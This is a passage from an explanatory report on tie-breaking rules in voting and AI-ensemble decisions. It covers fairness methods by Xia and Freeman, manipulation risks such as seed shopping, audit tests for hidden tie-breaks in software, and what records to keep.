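### When the most common class wins ties

The direction of the errors matters more in a system built to detect harmful content in German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system, in which nine fine-tuned models vote on each tweet. The system came first in all four tasks of a research competition.

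Two of the tasks have two classes, so nine votes cannot tie. The others have four and six classes, so the votes can split 4–4–1. In a tie, the system picks the tied class with the lowest number. Class one is "nothing", the label for tweets with none of the harmful or critical content the task looks for. It makes up 87.2% of the training tweets in the task about attacks on the democratic order and 96.8% in the task about violence.

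If four models vote for "nothing" and four for "agitation", the system therefore returns "nothing". One reason for this is the class's frequency. Another is that in the winning entry for the task about the democratic order, three of the nine models trained only on the other classes and cannot vote for "nothing", so its four votes are out of a possible six. Neither reason applies to a tie between "agitation" and "subversive", where one class wins only because it comes first on the list.

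A tie-breaking rule that gets most ties right may still do badly on the competition's measure, because that measure gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A moderator might also think it worse to miss a call to violence than to flag a harmless tweet, or the reverse. Choosing a rule therefore requires a judgment about which errors are worse, as well as data on how often each occurs.

### When there is no correct answer

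These experiments can compare tie-breaking rules because their questions have correct answers to check against. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues define a question as having a single correct response. That answer comes from outside the votes, so it can provide a reason to prefer one tied option over another.

When Ann prefers a and Bob prefers b because they want different things, there is no correct answer. An experimenter could instead score the options by how well they satisfy the voters. But the ballots are symmetric, so any score based on them that treats the voters and the options equally must be the same for a and b. Breaking the tie alphabetically would then score as well as tossing a coin, even though alphabetical order always picks a and the coin gives Bob a chance of getting b.

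## How to design and audit a tie-breaking rule

Before choosing a tie-breaking rule, a designer should check whether the system needs one. Some programs return a single answer only because nobody considered an alternative. If a single answer is necessary, the ballots may contain enough information to choose it fairly. If they don't, the designer has to use something other than the ballots, such as a priority list, a chair's casting vote or a random draw.

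### Whether to return one answer

A system can report a tie and leave the choice to someone else, which works well for a shortlist or a set of draft answers. But if the next person or program takes the first item, the order of the list becomes the tie-breaking rule. A program that displays tied options should therefore shuffle them.

Abstaining also has consequences. If a moderation system abstains whenever its votes tie, and posts stay up unless the system removes them, every tie favours the person who posted. If a person reviews the tied cases instead, that person has the same role as a chair and needs instructions about what to consider.

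A rule can also break ties by gathering more votes. When two options tie and every voter has to pick one, a single extra vote breaks the tie, but that voter then decides alone. If the question has a correct answer, it is better to continue until one option has a clear lead. Suppose each extra vote is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Stopping at a lead of one gives the right answer 60% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three raises this to 77% and takes about eight extra votes on average. If the votes are right only half the time, waiting for a lead of three takes nine extra votes on average and doesn't improve accuracy.

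### Using what the ballots still contain

To break a tie, Xia's most-popular-singleton-ranking method takes the rankings whose ballot count no other ranking shares and follows the most common of them. This is why a won the nine voters' Borda tie. Swapping voters doesn't change the counts, and renaming the options renames them in the chosen ranking too, so the method treats all voters equally and all options equally whenever such a ranking exists.

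The singleton method can still make a poor choice. Suppose five voters cast the ballots a, b, c; a, c, b; b, a, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Plurality ties a and b with two first places each. Only the ranking b, a, c has a count that no other ranking shares, so b wins, although three of the five voters prefer a to b. When exactly two options tie, a group can avoid this by first comparing them head to head and using the singleton method only if that comparison also ties. This still treats voters and options equally.

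The singleton method also uses its backup rule unnecessarily on some profiles, such as when Ann ranks a, b, c and Bob ranks c, b, a. Xia's most-favourable-permutation method corrects this.

1. Find every relabelling of the options that leaves the ballot counts unchanged, and set aside any tied option that one of these relabellings would move. If no tied option remains, use a backup rule.
2. Relabel the options so that the most common ranking reads a, b, c. If several rankings are equally common, do this for each one and compare the resulting tables of counts, with the rankings in alphabetical order. At the first row where the tables differ, keep the one with the higher count.
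3. Elect the remaining tied option whose new label comes first, then restore the original names.

For Ann and Bob, the first step leaves only b, so b wins a three-way Borda tie without a backup rule.

The second step matters when two rankings are equally common. Suppose two voters rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, a, b. Under plurality, a and b tie. The ranking a, b, c is already in the standard form. To put b, c, a into that form, we replace b with a, c with b, and a with c on every ballot.

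| Ranking | Count with original labels | Count after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 2 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 |

The tables first differ in the fourth row, where the table with the original labels has the higher count, so a wins. Preferring the higher count is a convention, and the opposite convention would have elected b. Either would be fair, because it depends on the pattern of the ballots and not on the options' names.

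Xia proves that this method treats voters and options equally on every profile where some way of choosing among the main rule's winners can do so. When voters rank all the options, a computer can apply the method quickly because it only has to try relabellings based on submitted rankings. For other kinds of ballot, the simplest version tries every possible relabelling, and there are about 6.2 billion of them for the 13 candidates in New York's 2021 mayoral primary.

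### Choosing an outside element

If the ballots are symmetric and none of the tied options is the status quo, something else must break the tie. Common tie-breaking rules differ in whom they help and how easily people can abuse them.

| Rule | Who gains | Can outsiders check the result? | How people can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Options high on the list | Yes, if the list is public | Choose an early name or filing time |
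| Status quo | People who oppose change | Yes | Aim for a tie instead of a win |
| Chair | The chair and members who agree | Only if the chair's ballot is public | Put pressure on one person |
| Random option | No option in advance | Only if the draw is public | Add near-copies of an option, or repeat the draw |
| Random ballot | Tied options that more voters prefer | Only if the draw is public | Repeat the draw |

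A casting vote gives the chair more power than it may appear to. Suppose a committee of ten chooses between two options, the chair votes and also breaks ties, and each member independently has an even chance of supporting either option. Changing the chair's vote would change the result 49% of the time, compared with 22% for any other member. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the options gives no member this extra power, but it favors the same options in every tie, so it is a poor choice for recurring decisions.

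Drawing an option at random gives each listed option an equal chance, but people can shift the odds by adding options. Suppose half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, and the group uses a rule based on head-to-head contests. If b's supporters add a near-copy of b and divide evenly between the two versions, all three options tie. A draw among them gives the two versions of b a combined chance of 2/3, instead of 1/2. Using a randomly drawn ballot to break the tie keeps that chance at 1/2, because half the ballots still rank a first. However, publishing the ballot to prove the draw was honest could identify a voter who submitted a long and unusual ranking.

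Computers usually make random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same result. Publishing the seed allows anyone to repeat the draw, but it doesn't prove that the organiser tried only that one. With two tied options, an organiser who tries ten seeds has a more than 99.9% chance of finding one that picks their preferred winner. A group can prevent this by agreeing before the vote to take the seed from a public source that nobody involved controls, such as a particular national lottery draw held after voting closes. This would answer much of the objection that led LiquidFeedback's developers to reject electronic draws.

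### Schemes that work with many voting rules

Some voting rules can produce ties partway through a count, so it may not be clear which options are tied for first place. Freeman and colleagues examine parallel universes tie-breaking, a general solution that follows every possible way of settling the intermediate ties and collects all the options that can win.

Suppose four voters rank the options a, b, c; c, b, a; b, a, c; and c, a, b, and the group uses instant runoff. Options a and b tie for elimination with one first-place vote each. Removing a leaves a 2–2 tie between b and c, and removing b leaves a 2–2 tie between a and c. Option c wins in two of the four ways to break these ties, while a and b win in one each.

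| Scheme | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one of the possible winners | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Draw a ballot and take its first choice among the possible winners | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Settle each tie at random during the count | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Finding every possible winner can take too long in a large instant-runoff election, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Settling each tie at random is easy, but each candidate's chance of winning can then depend on how a programmer divided the count into steps.

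Freeman and colleagues therefore propose changing the weight of each ballot by a tiny random amount and counting again. The changes are small enough that only an option already tied for first place can win. They recommend drawing them from a normal distribution, and prove that this is the only scheme of its kind that treats voters and options equally and meets four further conditions:

- it changes the weights only of rankings that somebody submitted
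- dividing the electorate into groups and changing each group's ballots separately makes no difference
- duplicating every ballot leaves the probabilities the same
- the random changes have finite variance, a technical condition that excludes some extreme distributions

The scheme also resists near-copies, which can only divide the chance that the original option would have had.

Its probabilities can be hard to justify, though. On the four ballots above, Borda gives every option four points. Under the normal scheme, c wins about 40% of the time, and a and b about 30% each. Two voters rank c first and two rank it last, so random changes in weight move its score further both up and down. This helps c because only the highest score counts, but it is not obvious that a divisive option should have better odds.

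When two options tie under Borda, the scheme is equivalent to tossing a coin. Six of the nine voters prefer a to b, but the scheme gives the two options equal chances, whereas a random ballot would choose a with probability 2/3. The scheme also cannot break most ties under Copeland, because small changes in weight rarely reverse a head-to-head contest. It is therefore most useful for organisations that run several voting rules and want one tie-breaking procedure for them all.

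### Testing an existing system

An auditor can find many tie-breaking rules without reading any code, by running the system on ballots that are known to tie.

The simplest test is to relabel the options. If we exchange a and b on the nine voters' ballots, four voters rank the options b, a, c, three rank them a, c, b, and two rank them c, b, a. A system that elected a from the original ballots should now elect b. If it elects a again, it is using the option's name, its position in the file or some other attribute. The auditor can identify which by changing one attribute at a time. The attributes tested should include creation times and identification numbers, because either can serve as a hidden fixed order.

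With three options, an auditor can easily test all six orders in which they could be compared. In *Refinements and randomised versions of some tournament solutions*, Kruger and Airiau study voting rules that compare options in sequence, and record the share of all possible orders in which each option wins. Suppose the nine voters first choose between two options and then between the winner and the third. Whichever option enters last wins, so each option wins in two of the six orders. An auditor who found this pattern would know that the order alone decides the result. Sixteen options, the number in each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections, have about 21 trillion orders, so the auditor would have to test a random sample.

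The next test is to shuffle the ballots. The result should stay the same, but in common software it may change. Python's `Counter.most_common()` lists tied options in the order they first appear. If four models vote b, a, a, b, a program that takes the top entry returns b. If the same votes arrive in the order a, b, b, a, it returns a, so whichever model reports first breaks the tie.

Rounding can have the same effect. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly higher than 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1. If two options receive these scores in these two orders, one wins when they should tie. An auditor can catch this by repeating the calculation with exact fractions.

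Testing random tie-breaking requires repeated runs. In 1,000 fair draws between two options, each should win between about 469 and 531 times in 95% of tests. The runs must use different seeds, since a program that resets its seed before each decision may repeat the same choice indefinitely.

Reading the code can reveal tie-breaking rules that the tests missed. Functions that find a maximum often return the first one when several are equal. A loop that replaces the current leader only when a later score is strictly higher also keeps the first, while one that accepts an equal score keeps the last. Sorting functions, database queries that don't specify an order, and thresholds such as "at least 50%" can also break ties. When a reference model breaks ties during training, there may be no line of code to find, so the auditor has to compare how often the model produces equally rewarded responses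 before and after training.

### A worked audit

Suppose a log contains 10,000 decisions between the same two options, a and b. Each voter picked one option, and 500 decisions (5%) ended in a tie. The software breaks ties alphabetically, so all 500 went to a. A fair draw would have given about 250 of them to each option. The rule therefore gave about 250 extra wins to a, or 2.5% of all decisions.

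If the options divided the other 9,500 decisions equally, replaying the log under different rules would give the following results.

| Tie-breaking rule | Outcomes that change | Total wins for a |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical, as used | None | 5,250 |
| Reverse alphabetical | 500 (5%) | 4,750 |
| Random option | About 250 (2.5%) | About 5,000 |
| Random ballot | About 250 (2.5%) | About 5,000 |

The two random rules give the same odds here because tied options have equal numbers of ballots. An audit report should include both the largest share of outcomes that any tie-breaking rule could change, 5%, and the amount by which the current rule raises a's share of wins, 2.5 percentage points. If each tie involves k options and the rule always chooses the same one, that option's extra share of wins is the tie rate multiplied by (1 − 1/k). For three-way ties in 5% of decisions, that is 3.3 percentage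 points.

Chance cannot explain a's 500 wins, since fair draws would usually have given it between 228 and 272. Without the record of ties, the total of 5,250 would be much weaker evidence, because a might have been more popular. A replay is limited because it assumes that people would have voted the same way under another rule, and it leaves out any effect one decision had on later ones.

If the decisions have correct answers, the auditor can also test whether a proposed rule does better than arbitrary ones, as Chetlapalli and colleagues did with 300 rules for forecasting. Suppose one option in each of the 500 ties is correct, and someone proposes choosing the longer answer. Arbitrary rules would get 250 ties right on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 if the cases are independent. About one in seven would get at least 262 right, so that score would be unimpressive for the proposed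 rule, but hardly any would reach 290.

### Certifying that a choice was fair

When a system chooses among tied options, it may be unclear whether it had to treat them unequally or did so for no reason. In 2024, Xia designed algorithms that return a certificate with each decision. The certificate is 1 if the decision satisfies anonymity and neutrality on that profile, and 0 if no rule that returns a single decision could have satisfied both.

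The algorithm computes the certificate by turning the ballots into a network and looking for symmetries. Suppose four voters each approve two options, with ballots {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The network has a point for each option and a line for each ballot. Swapping a and d while keeping b and c in place leaves the network unchanged. The outcomes a fair rule can give for these ballots depend on the kind of decision.

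| Decision | Fair choices | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | b or c | 1 |
| A committee of two | {a, d} or {b, c} | 1 |
| A ranking of three options | None | 0 |

A committee treats a and d equally if it includes both or excludes both. A ranking of three options would have to include a or d, and nothing in the ballots justifies where it goes.

Xia has a second version of the certificate for groups that already have a main rule. Suppose the group fills two seats by counting approvals. Option b has three, a and d have two each, and c has one, so the possible committees are {a, b} and {b, d}. Exchanging a and d turns one into the other, so the certificate is 0. It was 1 in the table for a committee of two because a different main rule could have chosen {b, c}. An auditor therefore has to say whether a certificate covers every possible rule or only ways of breaking ties under the current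 one.

The algorithms run in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than trying every relabelling. They rely on László Babai's work on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Xia proves that for many kinds of ballots and decisions, computing the certificate is as hard as that problem. This difficulty should rarely affect a committee, because the calculation takes polynomial time when the number of options is bounded.

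In the worked audit, all 500 ties would have a certificate of 0, because swapping the two options always leaves the counts unchanged. This does not justify the alphabetical rule, because the certificate only covers rules that always return the same decision for the same ballots. A fair draw could still have given both options an equal chance.

### What to record

An auditor can run these tests only if the system has kept the necessary information. For every tie, the record should contain:

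- the ballots, or the number of each kind
- the options that tied, their scores, and the stage of the count at which they tied
- the main rule and tie-breaking rule, with version numbers
- the fixed order, chair's ballot or random seed that settled the tie, and its source
- who chose the tie-breaking rule, and whether they did so before seeing the votes
- the option chosen, and whether choosing another would have changed the final result

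The last item can require a second count. Without one, an organisation may know that its software used the tie-breaking rule but not whether the rule affected the result. Behrens described this problem at LiquidFeedback.

Public documentation should at least state the tie-breaking rule. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "democratic system card", a structured description of how a process makes decisions and how well it does so. The paper's example card for the Habermas Machine states that a model predicts each participant's ranking of the candidate statements and that "a social choice function" combines the rankings, but it does not name the function or give a tie-breaking rule. The omission matters because the machine works with small groups, which can easily tie.

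The card is a partial example, so it doesn't show that the developers had no tie-breaking rule. According to the card, people outside the process cannot easily audit the algorithms. The template includes questions about whether outsiders can obtain, understand and verify information about how a system reaches decisions, and a tie-breaking rule would fit there. But none of the questions mentions ties, so someone completing the card could easily overlook them. Adding a question about what happens when options tie, and who decided this, would be a simple improvement.

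### Whether rare ties are worth the effort

A tie-breaking rule can settle many cases even when ties are rare. If a service makes a million decisions a day and 0.1% of them tie, the rule settles 1,000 cases daily. Xia suggests that conflicts between equal treatment and choosing a single winner may matter little in practice, particularly in frequent, low-stakes decisions supported by AI. His mathematical results show that these conflicts become rare as the number of voters per decision grows, but a service can make millions of decisions with only five voters each.

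Freeman and colleagues also reply that small groups often tie, and that some of these groups make important decisions. They add that ties can affect how people vote even when none occurs, because a strategic voter considers only the situations in which one ballot could change the result. That includes considering how the system would settle a tie.

The effort put into designing and auditing a rule should depend on how often ties occur and how much is at stake. Coworkers choosing where to have lunch can toss a coin and keep no record. A legislature may see a tied election only once in several decades, but it should still agree on a public draw in advance, since the draw could decide who controls the chamber, as it did in Virginia. A company that makes thousands of automated decisions should at least count its ties and run the relabelling test, which may take an afternoon. If ties affect one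 decision in a million and nobody loses much, the company can reasonably stop there.
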